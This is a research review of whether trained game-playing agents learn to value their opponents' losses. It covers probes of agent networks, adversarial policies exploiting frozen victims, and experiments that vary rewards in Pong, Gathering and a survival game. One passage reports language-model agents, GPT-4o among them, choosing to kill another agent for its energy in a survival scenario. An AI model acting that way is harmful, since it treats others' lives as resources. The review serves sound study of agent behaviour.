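Of the measurements that Hawili and colleagues can record in a game, 81 percent identify who did what to whom. They do not name a measure of attacks that change nothing, but researchers could build several from the game's records:

| What to count | Why it could be excess harm | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Damage beyond a victim's remaining health | The victim would have died anyway | Teammates choose their attacks at the same moment, and a heal could still have saved the victim |
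| Damage to an enemy that later recovers fully | No kill follows | The attack may have driven the enemy away |
| Hits that free an enemy from the Hunter's trap | The hit ends a stun that helps the attacker's own team | The hit may be part of a quick kill |

The training rewards make the count of surplus damage harder to interpret. The teams received nothing for damage beyond an enemy's remaining health, but every agent whose attack landed in the time step when the enemy died earned a reward of 0.05. An agent could therefore earn the reward by joining an attack on an enemy that was about to die anyway, so training may have taught agents to make such hits even when they changed nothing in the game.

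Some wasted actions harm nobody. In the three games against the human expert, the trained team's Mage used its temporary damage boost 16 times, each time with no enemy in reach. Counting these uses would make the Mage seem aggressive, even though it did less damage than usual while the boost was active.

Hits on trapped enemies are the most promising of the three measures, because such a hit can make the attacker's team lose an advantage. But the attacker receives a reward of 0.001 for each health point of damage, so the training reward could explain some of these hits. Researchers would have to repeat the count with teams trained only on wins and losses to find out whether the hits reflect anything more.

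## Inside the networks: what agents represent about opponents

Counts of tags, kills and blocks show what agents did but not why, so researchers have also examined the networks themselves. They have tested which facts about a game they can read from a network's internal state, trained small extra networks to turn that state into forecasts, and measured how an agent's choices change when the researchers move another player. These methods can show whether an agent keeps track of its opponents. Keeping track of them does not show that it values their losses, since an agent needs to know where its opponents are both to attack them and to avoid them.

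### Reading facts from a capture the flag agent

The capture the flag agents have recurrent networks, which carry an internal state, a long list of numbers, from each step to the next as a memory. To find out what this state contains, Jaderberg and colleagues used linear probes, simple statistical models that each predict the answer to one yes-or-no question from the internal state alone.

1. They wrote 40 questions about the game, such as whether the agent has the flag. They asked each one about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 facts.
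2. They recorded the agent's internal state in 4.5 million game situations and took the true answers from the game engine.
3. For each fact, they fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the answer is yes:

   P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the agent's internal state, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b. The agent's own network does not change. The researchers tested each probe on matches they had not used to fit it. If the probe was accurate, they said the agent had "knowledge" of the fact.

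A probe's score is the chance that it gives a higher probability to a random "yes" situation than to a random "no" situation, so guessing scores 50 percent. The probe for whether both flags had been dropped and were lying away from their bases scored 91 percent on the full agent and 70 percent on an agent trained by ordinary self-play with the game's standard points.

The agent learned first about its own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag. It learned immediately useful facts about flags before facts about tagging or its teammate's situation. This order fits the rewards, which at first gave a large weight to picking up the opponents' flag and only later doubled the weight on tagging. Nothing in the order suggests that the agent learned about opponents early on except where this helped it earn rewards.

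The agents were not trained to answer these questions, but they were trained to predict their own upcoming rewards as a side task. Those rewards included bonuses for tags and penalties for opponents' captures. Training therefore favored tracking opponents' successes even before the agents could do much about them.

#### Neurons for a flag carrier

Jaderberg and colleagues also looked for single neurons whose activity was enough to show whether a particular fact was true. For each fact, they searched for the neuron and cutoff value that best separated "yes" from "no", and called the neuron selective if this separation was more than 97 percent accurate over 100 matches. One such neuron was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag. This information was spread over many neurons after 45,000 training games, but a single neuron carried it by about 200,000 games.

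Another neuron represented whether an opponent was holding a flag. The researchers measured which parts of the picture most affected it. In one scene, the neuron was most sensitive to the opponent carrying the flag, then to both opponents. After the carrier was tagged and the flag was back, it was most sensitive to the information on the screen.

The display includes the status of the flags, so the network could partly read from it whether an opponent had one, without inferring anything about the opponent. The agent also had a similar neuron for a teammate with the flag. A dedicated neuron is therefore evidence that a fact was useful, but we can learn very little from it about the agent's attitude to the player.

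### What football players keep about their opponents

In their 2021 study of humanoid football, Liu and colleagues fitted one set of probes to the players' internal states and another to the raw observations the players received. If a probe predicts a fact better from the internal state than from the observations, the network has made that fact easier to read, and if it predicts it worse, the network has lost some of the information.

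They used 500,000 moments from 512 games. The scores below average the accuracy on "yes" and "no" cases, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Fact | Probe on observations | Probe on internal state |
|---|---|---|
| The player itself is closest to the ball | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Its teammate is closest to the ball | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| An opponent is closest to the ball | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| An opponent is within 2 meters of the home goal | 0.77 | 0.89 |
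| Its teammate is on the ground | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| An opponent is on the ground | 0.85 | 0.68 |

The network made it easier to read who was closest to the ball and whether an opponent was near the goal. It lost information about which other players had fallen, more for opponents than for the teammate. A more flexible probe scored only 0.69 on fallen opponents, so the missing information was probably lost rather than stored in a more complicated form.

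A player that aimed to knock opponents over would need to notice whether it had succeeded, so the low score for fallen opponents is modest evidence against such an aim. It does not show that the players were indifferent to all of their opponents' losses, because the loss that counts in football is conceding a goal. Liu and colleagues suggest that facts such as whether a teammate has fallen may matter less to what a player does next.

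Stronger players also tend to track the game better. Researchers compared five players of different strengths from one population and could predict future game facts, including facts about opponents, more accurately from the internal states of the stronger ones. This is consistent with the networks tracking opponents because it helps them win. The title of *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) states a similar finding for partners.

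### Probes of newer game-playing models

Researchers now also probe language models that play games. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), linear probes estimate an opponent's strategy in a repeated game, or the opponent's secret card, from a model's internal state. The researchers also ask the model for this information directly. Comparing its answers with the probes' estimates can show whether the model has information about its opponent that it does not report. The 2018 to 2021 agents could not be questioned because they did not use language.

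*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) applies probes to a poker-playing transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Some of the probes estimate equity, a player's expected share of the pot. Equity is closer to a value than a flag's location is, but measuring it cannot distinguish a wish to win from a wish to see the opponent lose, because in a two-player game a larger expected share for one player means a smaller share for the other.

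### Forecasts from OpenAI Five

An agent's intentions are often hard to infer from its play, so Berner and colleagues added prediction heads to OpenAI Five. These are small networks that make forecasts from a hero's internal state. One estimated the probability that the team would win, and others estimated whether the hero would soon help destroy each enemy building.

The heads were hard to train because OpenAI Five learned from 30-second segments of a match, and most segments end long before anyone knows who wins. The training target for a segment was

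- 1 if it was the last segment and the team won
- 0 if it was the last segment and the team lost
- the head's own forecast at the end of the segment in all other cases

Over many games, information about the result therefore spread backward from the last segment to earlier ones. The building forecasts also gave less weight to later events, with a horizon of two minutes. A low forecast could mean either that the hero was unlikely to help destroy the building or that it would not do so soon.

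Training the building heads did not change the main network, so like probes they could only use information the network already contained. The win forecast did influence the main network, but with a very small weight.

#### What the forecasts registered

In the first game against the world champions, OG, the network's forecast of its chance of winning fell about 5 minutes in, when OpenAI Five unexpectedly lost three heroes in close succession. About 18 minutes in, OpenAI Five killed three human heroes in a row, gathered its own heroes and advanced, and the forecast rose to 95 percent. The network thus associated enemy deaths with a better chance of winning. This association is accurate in Dota 2, where a team with dead heroes is easier to beat, so it does not show that the deaths had any value apart from winning.

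The building forecasts changed with the fighting. When two heroes attacked a tower, the forecasts that they would help destroy it rose. The forecasts fell back to zero when the human players' heroes chased the two away. In the scene where most of OpenAI Five's heroes left a falling tower to chase its defenders, the forecasts also dropped for the heroes who left.

The drop shows that the heroes' internal states reflected the change of course, but it doesn't show whether they gave chase to protect the attack or to earn the reward for a kill. A head that predicted which enemy heroes each hero would help kill could show whether the network's predictions included kills from the chase. Researchers would still need to find out whether those kills had any value beyond their effect on the result.

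#### Opponents that play like copies

OpenAI Five also used its win forecast to choose heroes before a match. Its designers calculated the forecast for all 4,900,896 pairs of line-ups from a pool of 17 heroes. A program then chose the hero with the best forecast against the other side's strongest reply. After OG's first choice, OpenAI Five's predicted chance of winning rose from 52.8 to 65.1 percent.

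OpenAI Five learned these forecasts by playing copies and past versions of itself, so they describe opponents that play as it does. For example, it rated the hero Earthshaker poorly because its agents had trouble with the geometry of one of Earthshaker's abilities. It rated OG's choice of another hero, Riki, as optimal, although humans play Riki very differently from OpenAI Five. The network's representation of an opponent as strong or weak therefore partly reflects its own skills.

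### Moving an opponent to see what changes

Probes and prediction heads show what information a network contains, but the agent may not use all of it. In their 2019 football study, Liu and colleagues introduced counterfactual policy divergence, a method for testing whether an agent uses a given piece of information. They changed one part of what a player observed, such as an opponent's position, kept everything else the same, and measured how much the probabilities of the player's next action changed.

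Liu and colleagues give this formula in the 2021 study, here in slightly simpler notation:

CPD(π, b) = E[ D_KL( π(· | s′) ‖ π(· | s) ) ]

π is the player's policy, and b is the object that the researchers move, which can be the ball, the teammate or an opponent. s is what the player observes in the original situation, and s′ is what it observes after b has moved to a random place on the pitch. E is the average over many situations and new positions. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a choice among separate actions, it is

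D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) )

where p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities of action a after and before the move. It is zero if the move makes no difference.

Suppose a player approaches a certain opponent with probability 0.5, and after the researchers move the opponent, this rises to 0.8. The divergence is

0.8 ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.19

If the probability had instead fallen to 0.2, the divergence would also be 0.19. The measure shows how strongly an opponent's position affects a player, but a player that hunts its opponents can get the same score as one that avoids them.

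#### Teammates first, then opponents

In the 2019 study, Liu and colleagues tried ten alternative observations at each step. They used players without memory, because a remembered position would have conflicted with the altered one. The ball affected the players' choices most throughout training. Other players began to influence those choices more after about 5 billion training steps, when players spread out more and ran less directly at the ball. The teammate's position mattered more than either opponent's, especially between 5 and 20 billion steps. The researchers conclude that players learned to use a teammate before they took opponents into account.

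The paper also says that the gap between the teammate's and the opponents' influence eventually widened as opponents became more relevant. This is puzzling, because more attention to opponents would by itself narrow the gap.

The humanoid players developed similarly. After about five hours of training, the ball had 40 times as much influence on a player's choices as its teammate did and 700 times as much as either opponent. After 80 billion steps, or about six weeks, the ball had less than 5 times the teammate's influence and less than 10 times either opponent's. The gaps narrowed at least partly because the other players' influence had grown.

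Going by the early figures, a teammate had about 17 times the influence of an opponent. This gap has simpler possible explanations than attachment to the team developing before hostility to outsiders. In the humanoid study, a player's teammate was a copy of itself, so its movements may have been easier to learn to use than those of varied opponents. In the 2019 game, players passed through each other, so an opponent could not block anyone with its body and could affect play only through the ball.

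The measure also compares the teammate with one opponent at a time, but each player faced two opponents, whose positions together could matter more than either one alone. Researchers would have to move both opponents at once to compare the influence of the two teams.

### Tracking an opponent and valuing its loss

None of these measurements shows that an agent places a negative value on its opponents' rewards. In a two-team zero-sum game, benevolent, indifferent and spiteful teams all have the same best policies. All three would need to know where their opponents are, predict what they will do and adjust to their positions, so their networks could give the same results in all of these tests.

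A value function is the part of a trained system that estimates how much reward an agent will receive from now on. In the 2019 football study, Liu and colleagues trained a separate estimate for each kind of reward, including the reward for scoring and the penalty for conceding. Early in a match, the estimated rewards for moving toward the ball and sending it toward the goal made up most of the total. Once one team had a clear advantage, the estimates for scoring and conceding dominated.

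An opponent's approaching goal thus affected the predicted value, because conceding reduced the player's reward. As the players' rewards evolved during training, this penalty first fell toward zero and later rose again, when the players began to put more weight on defending. For a time, then, selection by match results favored players whose own rewards barely depended on the opponents' goals, even though the game was zero-sum.

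To test passing, Liu and colleagues set up a scene in which one player had the ball, its teammate waited on one wing and two opponents stood in the middle. They varied the ball's direction and checked whether the value estimate for scoring was higher when the ball went toward the teammate's side. The correlation was negative for roughly the first ten hours of training but between 0.2 and 0.4 by the end, when the player also kicked the ball toward the teammate's side 60 percent of the time.

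This design combines a controlled change, a value estimate and a check on behavior. A test of how agents value their opponents' losses could use all three.

### A test with a harmless gain

Such a test would check whether the agent's predicted value falls when an opponent is about to gain something that cannot affect the match. Suppose OpenAI Five is 45 minutes into a match and about to destroy the enemy's ancient, the building that decides the game. Far away, an enemy hero is about to gain 500 experience from dying creeps. Researchers would compare the agent's predicted value in this scene with its predicted value in the same scene without the creeps. They would have to take the readings just before the gain, because a value function covers only future rewards.

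The win forecast should be the same in both scenes, which would confirm that the network represents the gain as harmless. But the value estimate should be slightly lower when the enemy is about to gain, because OpenAI Five's training reward subtracts the enemy team's average. The experience is worth 500 × 0.002 = 1 to the enemy hero, so it lowers each opposing hero's reward by 0.2, or about 0.02 at this stage of the match.

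A drop of 0.02 would therefore reflect only the training reward, but a consistently larger drop would need another explanation. Since 0.02 is tiny compared with the reward of 5 for winning, the researchers would have to average over many scenes to detect it. Agents trained only on wins and losses would make a cleaner test, because their predicted value should not fall.

Even an unexplained drop could be a mistake, because opponents' gains were usually harmful in training and the network might treat a harmless one the same way. If the win forecast also fell, a mistake would be the likelier explanation. The researchers could repeat the test with a gain by a neutral player to see whether the estimate falls only for opponents or for anyone outside the team.

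They would also have to check what the agent does. A value function helps to train the policy, but the trained policy chooses actions without using it, so a low estimate may not lead to a hostile act. A hero would count as spiteful only if it kept giving up some of its own reward to stop the harmless gain.

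## Unfamiliar opponents: how far the tactics were fitted to particular rivals

An agent can win because it plays well against anyone, or because it has learned the weaknesses of the opponents it trained with. The difference matters because a general disposition toward outsiders would have to extend to outsiders the agent has never met. Researchers have tested agents against people, against attackers trained only to beat them, and against teams from other training runs. Several of the best-known attacks are one-against-one, so they provide only indirect evidence about teams.

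### People who looked for weaknesses

Two professional game testers tried to find a way to beat Jaderberg and colleagues' capture the flag agents. They played as a team, could talk to each other, and always faced the same pair of agents. After six hours, the testers were winning consistently on one complex map that the agents had not trained on. They had played exploratory games to learn the agents' preferred routes, drawn maps, and coordinated their flag runs to avoid those routes.

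This approach stopped working when every game took place on a new map, as it had in the agents' training. Even after twelve hours of practice, the testers won only 25 percent of these games and drew 6.3 percent. The agents' skill thus carried over to human opponents, but the agents had habits that a patient opponent could learn, and they could not respond because their networks no longer changed. The testers' success on the single map does not show that the agents' tactics were fitted to their training opponents, because any agent that had stopped learning and followed regular routes would have the same weakness.

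Berner and colleagues tested OpenAI Five against far more people to find out whether creative or unusual play could beat it consistently. Over four days it played 7,257 public games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4 percent of them, counting abandoned games as wins. Excluding abandoned games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 percent. Twenty-nine teams beat it, in 42 games altogether.

However, the teams played an average of only 2.3 games each, so they could easily have missed a weakness that takes six hours to find. At least one team won more than once, but a strong team could do that without finding a particular weakness.

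A second version of the Dota 2 system provides further evidence of general skill. OpenAI trained it from scratch through self-play, and it won over 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five, an opponent from a different training run. However, the two versions were trained with the same method and may have played alike.

### Winning by confusing one opponent

Training against a single fixed opponent can produce much narrower skills. Hawili and colleagues cite a case from Google Research Football, a simulated football game. An agent trained against a frozen earlier agent learned to beat it but played poorly against the game's built-in bot.

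A frozen opponent is easier to exploit because the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. In an ordinary game, the next situation depends on the current situation s and both players' actions:

s′ ~ T(s, a, b)

Here a is the attacker's action, b is the opponent's, and T gives the probability of each possible next situation s′. If the opponent's policy for choosing b never changes, the attacker has an ordinary one-player learning problem and is rewarded for anything that makes this one opponent fail.

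In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used this method in one-on-one games between simulated robots. An adversarial policy is trained to make a particular opponent, the victim, perform badly. The victims had learned by self-play for at least 680 million steps, while the adversarial policies trained for 20 million.

In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An attacker trained as the blocker lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The attacker won 86 percent of games, compared with 47 percent for a normal blocker.

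To find out why, Gleave and colleagues ran the same games with a runner that could not see the blocker. They replaced the runner's observations of the blocker's position with fixed values typical of the start of a game.

| Share of games the blocker wins | Normal blocker | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Runner can see the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Runner cannot see the blocker | 78% | 1% |

The blinded runner did worse against a normal blocker but almost always beat the attacker. The attacker therefore won by affecting what the runner saw, not by physically blocking it. Unusual behavior alone was not enough, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 percent of games against the normal runner. The attacker had found postures that made this particular network choose bad actions.

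Gleave and colleagues then retrained the runner against its attacker, which cut the attacker's win rate from 87 to about 10 percent. But the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker, and a new attacker trained against it won at least as often as the first had. The new attacker lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner.

Both attackers received the same reward for winning, although tripping looks more aggressive than lying still. The second attacker tripped the runner after retraining had made the runner harder to confuse. So even with the same reward, how an attacker harms its opponent can depend on that opponent's weaknesses.

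Go, another one-against-one game, offers an even clearer case of narrow fitting. According to *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024), adversarial policies win over 77 percent of games against Go programs stronger than human champions, but lose to ordinary amateurs. These policies have learned very little about beating opponents in general.

### Exploiters in AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the one-against-one strategy game StarCraft II, deliberately used attackers with narrow strategies to keep self-play from cycling through the same strategies. *AlphaStar* (2019) compares this to practicing with friends, who don't need to beat everyone because their job is to expose the player's flaws.

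Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league with three kinds of agent:

- Main agents try to beat every opponent in the league, including past versions of themselves.
- Main exploiters train against the main agents and look for their weaknesses.
- League exploiters look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

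When a main exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70 percent of games, or reaches its time limit, the league keeps a frozen copy of it as an opponent. The league then resets the exploiter to a network trained to imitate human players, so that it can look for new ways to win.

In at least half of their training games, main agents met past players chosen by how hard they were to beat. An opponent's chance of selection was proportional to

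(1 − x)^p

where x is the main agent's probability of beating that opponent, and p is a positive number that controls how strongly the choice favors difficult opponents. With p = 2, an opponent that the main agent beats 90 percent of the time has a weight of 0.01, and one that it beats half the time has a weight of 0.25. The harder opponent therefore appears 25 times as often, until the main agent learns to deal with it.

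Exploiters seem to have made the main agents better against opponents in general. In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues rated main agents against a separate set of test agents on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. Main agents trained without exploiters reached 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. An agent rated 1,824 should beat one rated 1,540 about 84 percent of the time.

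AlphaStar also placed above 99.8 percent of ranked human players online, but it played anonymously, so its opponents could not practice against it as the capture the flag testers had. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games do not directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar through repeated play. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later introduced exploiters that were much better at finding weaknesses, which suggests that the original exploiters had missed some.

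An exploiter keeps attacking the same few opponents because its designers chose them as targets, and its victories were meant to make the main agents stronger. These repeated attacks are therefore weak evidence of ill will toward those opponents, and even weaker evidence of ill will toward outsiders in general.

### Attacks on trained teams

Ma and colleagues extended adversarial policies to games between two teams. Their attackers control one team and see only part of the field, so they often can't locate all their victims. With N victims, the method divides the game into N + 1 smaller games according to how many victims an attacker can see. Against two victims, for example, an attacker learns separate policies for seeing none, one or both, and switches between them during the match. Some of these situations are rare, so the policies share part of their training experience.

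In two simple team games, this method worked better than an earlier attack designed for single opponents. The victims' networks also responded very differently to the attackers than to normal opponents, as in Gleave and colleagues' one-against-one games. Playing as a team evidently does not protect agents from attacks fitted to their weaknesses.

Defenses have had mixed results. Ma and colleagues found that retraining the victims against their attackers was not enough, and that fine-tuning the victims or having them switch among several policies reduced the damage only moderately. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) reports more encouraging results, though in one-against-one games. Victims retrained against its stronger attackers also became substantially more resistant to attackers trained with other methods.

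A defense that works against one attacker may also fail when the number of attackers changes. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that an existing defense worked well with one victim and one attacker if the defender knew about the attacker beforehand, but collapsed when it faced a different number of retrained attackers.

Another approach, used in minimax play, trains teams for the worst case instead of repairing one weakness at a time. *Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for team policies that hold up even against perfectly coordinated opponents. In games including Google Research Football, its method left teams less exploitable than the best earlier method. A team trained this way might treat familiar and unfamiliar opponents more alike,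 but only because it trained for the strongest possible opponent.

### Strangers as rivals and as teammates

In cross-play, agents from separate training runs play with or against each other. Hawili and colleagues used it to study the winning team from their five-a-side combat tournament. In training, this team had faced its current version in 60 percent of games, recent copies of itself in 20 percent, six fixed models in 15 percent and two scripted teams in 5 percent.

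The winner beat those two scripted teams by averages of 7.7 and 8.0 points per game. It beat a third scripted team, which it had never trained against, by 7.6. Having trained against an opponent made almost no difference here, even on maps that were new to the winner. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had used games against the third team to help choose which saved version of the winner to enter.

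The expert human beat the winner in all three of their games, by 17, 12 and 20 points. No other team had beaten it by more than 14 points in 960 games on the same maps. The human's advantage was mainly better timing. The human's agents used 89 percent of their special abilities within four time steps of a teammate's, while the trained team's agents did so 57 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The trained team's problem was therefore poor coordination, which may have nothing to do with the rivals it trained against. The human had also designed the game and had unlimited time for each move.

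The teams did badly in unfamiliar positions, even against familiar opponents. Hawili and colleagues had the nine tournament teams play the two scripted teams from training in eight endgames that were nearly lost but had a proven way to win. The tournament teams won 23 of 18,432 games, and none did significantly better than a team that acted at random.

Unfamiliar teammates caused much more trouble than unfamiliar rivals. Hawili and colleagues replaced one of the winning team's five agents with an agent of the same class from a team trained by another method. The team did worse with 24 of the 25 replacements, by between 0.8 and 7.2 points per game, and with four of them it lost more often than it won. The other agents did not adjust to the new teammate. They stood almost exactly where they always did, and the Priest healed 19 of the 20 replacements that were not Priests less, relative to the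 damage they took, than it had healed the original agents.

The simplest explanation for the Priest's worse care of strangers is that the team had learned to rely on where its usual partners stand. A Priest can heal only agents within reach, and within each class, the team lost more points with strangers that stood farther from their teammates. Favoritism toward its own kind seems less likely, because the Priest's observations identify other agents only as allies or enemies and don't show which training run a teammate came from.

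The difference between rivals and teammates also fits the training, in which the winner met a variety of opponents but played only beside copies of itself. The capture the flag agents, which drew their teammates from a population of 30, coped better with unfamiliar players. In a tournament with 40 people, a human beat a pair of agents only with an agent as a teammate, and the chance of winning was then 5 percent.

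Even in a purely cooperative game, with no opposing side, agents can fail badly with partners they have not trained with. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an agent trained by self-play in the cooking game Overcooked scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses.

### Skill against strangers and attitude toward them

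The attackers in Gleave and colleagues' experiments are unlikely to have learned a general disposition toward outsiders. The first attacker had learned postures that disrupted one network, and those postures were nearly useless against a runner that could not see the attacker. The reward for beating one opponent is enough to explain such narrow learning.

An agent's success against unfamiliar opponents does not measure what it is trying to do to them. An agent could place a negative value on every opponent's reward and still know how to harm only one of them. Tactics that work only against a particular rival are therefore evidence against a general disposition to harm opponents, but they do not rule it out.

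Beating many unfamiliar opponents does not establish such a disposition either. OpenAI Five beat thousands of unfamiliar teams, but it could win each game only by defeating the other team, so a team indifferent to its opponents would have fought just as hard.

A better test would compare how often agents try to harm familiar and unfamiliar opponents after the match is decided. If they kept attacking only the familiar ones, their behavior would look like a habit tied to those rivals. If they attacked both equally, it could be either a general disposition or a habit triggered by anything the game marks as an enemy.

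## Experiments that change the reward and keep the game

To test whether agents harm their opponents only for the reward, researchers can change the reward and leave the rest of the game alone. If they do, they should attack less when attacks earn less reward. If agents keep attacking when attacks earn no reward, the attacks need another explanation, such as habit, poor training or spite.

Most researchers who change the reward and keep the game train new agents for each version of the reward. This shows how agents learn to behave under each reward, but not whether an agent that has already learned to attack would stop if the reward changed, because no agent goes through the change. Testing that requires putting a trained agent in a situation where attacking no longer increases its reward. There are few experiments of either kind, and only one small study includes teams.

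### Pong: changing the reward for a point

In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues used the video game Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. A player that missed the ball always received −1, but the reward ρ for getting the ball past the other player varied from +1 to −1 between training runs. At ρ = 1, this is ordinary zero-sum Pong. At ρ = −1, both players lose a point whenever either one misses, so they share an interest in keeping the ball in play.

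A pair of players learned under each value of ρ for 12.5 million time steps. These are some of the averages from ten games after training:

| ρ | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

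The researchers used wall bounces as a rough measure of aggressive play, since steeply angled shots bounce off the walls on their way across. By this measure, aggression almost disappeared once scoring carried a large enough penalty. The most cooperative players moved to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball straight across to each other, sometimes indefinitely.

In Robohub's *How friendly is your AI?*, wall bounces peak at ρ = 0.25, and rallies lengthen from about 6 hits to about 410 as ρ falls from −0.5 to −0.75, although the researchers describe the change from competition to cooperation as smooth. A gradual change in reward can evidently produce a sudden change in behavior, probably because the players either find the cooperative strategy or don't.

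At ρ = 0, the players still tried to score although a point earned them nothing. In the journal version of the study, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017), in *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, explain that scoring still helps a player because it ends the rally before that player can miss. The advantage of scoring over missing is

ρ − (−1) = 1 + ρ

The difference between a player's reward when its opponent misses the ball (ρ) and its reward when it misses the ball itself is 2 at ρ = 1, 1 at ρ = 0, 0.25 at ρ = −0.75 and zero only at ρ = −1. When ρ is between 0 and −1, both players would do best to keep the ball in play forever, but a player that can't do this is still better off if the other misses first. A player therefore has a reason to beat its opponent even at ρ = 0, and trying to do so is not evidence of spite.

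Serving is a cleaner test, because a player cannot lose a point while the ball is out of play. When ρ was zero or negative, a contest could not earn the players anything, and they stopped choosing to serve. The ball returned to play only when one of their occasional random actions launched it, after about 400 frames. They still competed once it was in play.

The players may still have served too readily when scoring earned a small reward. At ρ = 0.5, two equally good players can each expect (0.5 − 1) / 2 = −0.25 from a rally, yet they served after only 148 frames. Tampuu and colleagues point out that serving can still be worthwhile when the opponent is badly placed. They also found that players in the zero-sum version overestimated their future rewards, expecting about 0.5 when equal players should expect about zero. If the same error occurred at ρ = 0.5, the players may have competed too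 much because they overestimated their own rewards rather than because they valued the other's loss.

Each pair of players trained with only one value of ρ, so the experiment didn't test a switch between cooperation and competition in either direction. The Robohub article leaves open how quickly an agent could switch from cooperation to competition.

### Gathering: attacks that pay only indirectly

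In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) kept the reward fixed and varied how useful it was to remove an opponent. In their game Gathering, two players earn 1 for each apple they collect. Each player also has a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. Removing a player doesn't directly change either player's reward, and it helps the attacker only by letting them collect apples without competition.

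After 40 million training steps, players used the beam more often when apples grew back slowly or when a removed player stayed away longer.

Whether an attacker gains apples depends on how long the other player stays away and how fast apples grow back. Suppose one new apple appears every 10 steps and two players share them equally, so each collects 0.05 apples per step. A player that spends 10 steps aiming gives up 0.5 apples. If the other player then stays away for 50 steps, the attacker collects 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 extra apples. If it stays away for only 5 steps, the attacker collects 0.25 extra apples, fewer than it gave up. If apples grow back faster than one player can pick them, the attacker gains nothing by removing the other player.

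Leibo and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the discount factor. Players that gave more weight to later rewards generally attacked more, as one would expect, since the extra apples come after the attack. But when apples were very abundant, even these players did not learn to attack.

Players could also attack to protect themselves, because a player that never used its beam risked losing its share of the apples to one that did. When the researchers matched aggressive policies against peaceful ones, most of the social dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither attacks than if both do.

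Agents with larger neural networks attacked more in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack, a hunting game in which two wolves earn more if they are together at the catch. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that a larger network helps with the harder skill in each game. Aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

The way a situation is described can change how a language model acts, even if the payoffs stay the same. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed two agents side by side with little energy and no food, and gave them no goal. Either agent could kill the other and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials, but in only 16.7 percent when the prompt presented the situation as a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with either prompt,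 and five of the eight models never attacked. All the attack rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each may come from as few as six trials.

### A survival game with and without teams

In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, which comes from a master's thesis, Fanti (2023) varied both the reward and the use of teams. The agents move around a walled room, pick up items that restore health, and can hit others with a short-range weapon. They lose health when outside a "safe zone" that moves and shrinks until it disappears.

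Fanti used three levels of competitiveness:

| Level | Each step alive | Each step dead | Killing an opponent | Dying | The game ends when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | everyone is dead |
| Medium | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | one agent or team is left |
| High | 1 | −1 | 100 | −100 | one agent or team is left |

Fanti ran each level as a free-for-all, which had only two agents, and as two against two, with teammates sharing their reward. Each version trained for 10 million steps. Fanti then watched the agents play:

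| Level | Free-for-all with two agents | Two against two |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Almost always attacked an opponent in range, but did not seek it out | Almost always attacked opponents in range, but did not seek them out |
| Medium | Learned not to attack an opponent in range, both with and without boxes in the room | Almost always attacked opponents in range, but did not seek them out |
| High | Behaved inconsistently and killed rarely | Attacked opponents in range, but did not seek them out |

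In the free-for-all, agents killed most often at the low level, where a kill earned nothing, though still less than once per game on average. They killed much less often at the high level, where a kill earned 100, so harm apparently did not increase with the reward for it.

#### What a kill cost the killer

The rule for ending the game explains much of this. At the low level, an agent that kills its opponent keeps receiving a reward of 1 per step for as long as it survives. At the medium level with two agents, a kill ends the game, so the killer stops receiving rewards. If it could have survived another 200 steps, it loses about 87 in discounted reward, using Fanti's discount factor of 0.99.

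Despite its name, the medium level gave the two agents almost the same interests. Each earned 1 per step until one of them died, and Fanti notes that their total rewards differed by only 1. The agents that held back, which Fanti calls "pacifist", had a selfish reason to keep their opponent alive, so their restraint isn't evidence that they valued its reward.

A similar calculation helps explain the scarcity of kills at the high level. An agent that could live forever would earn

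1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

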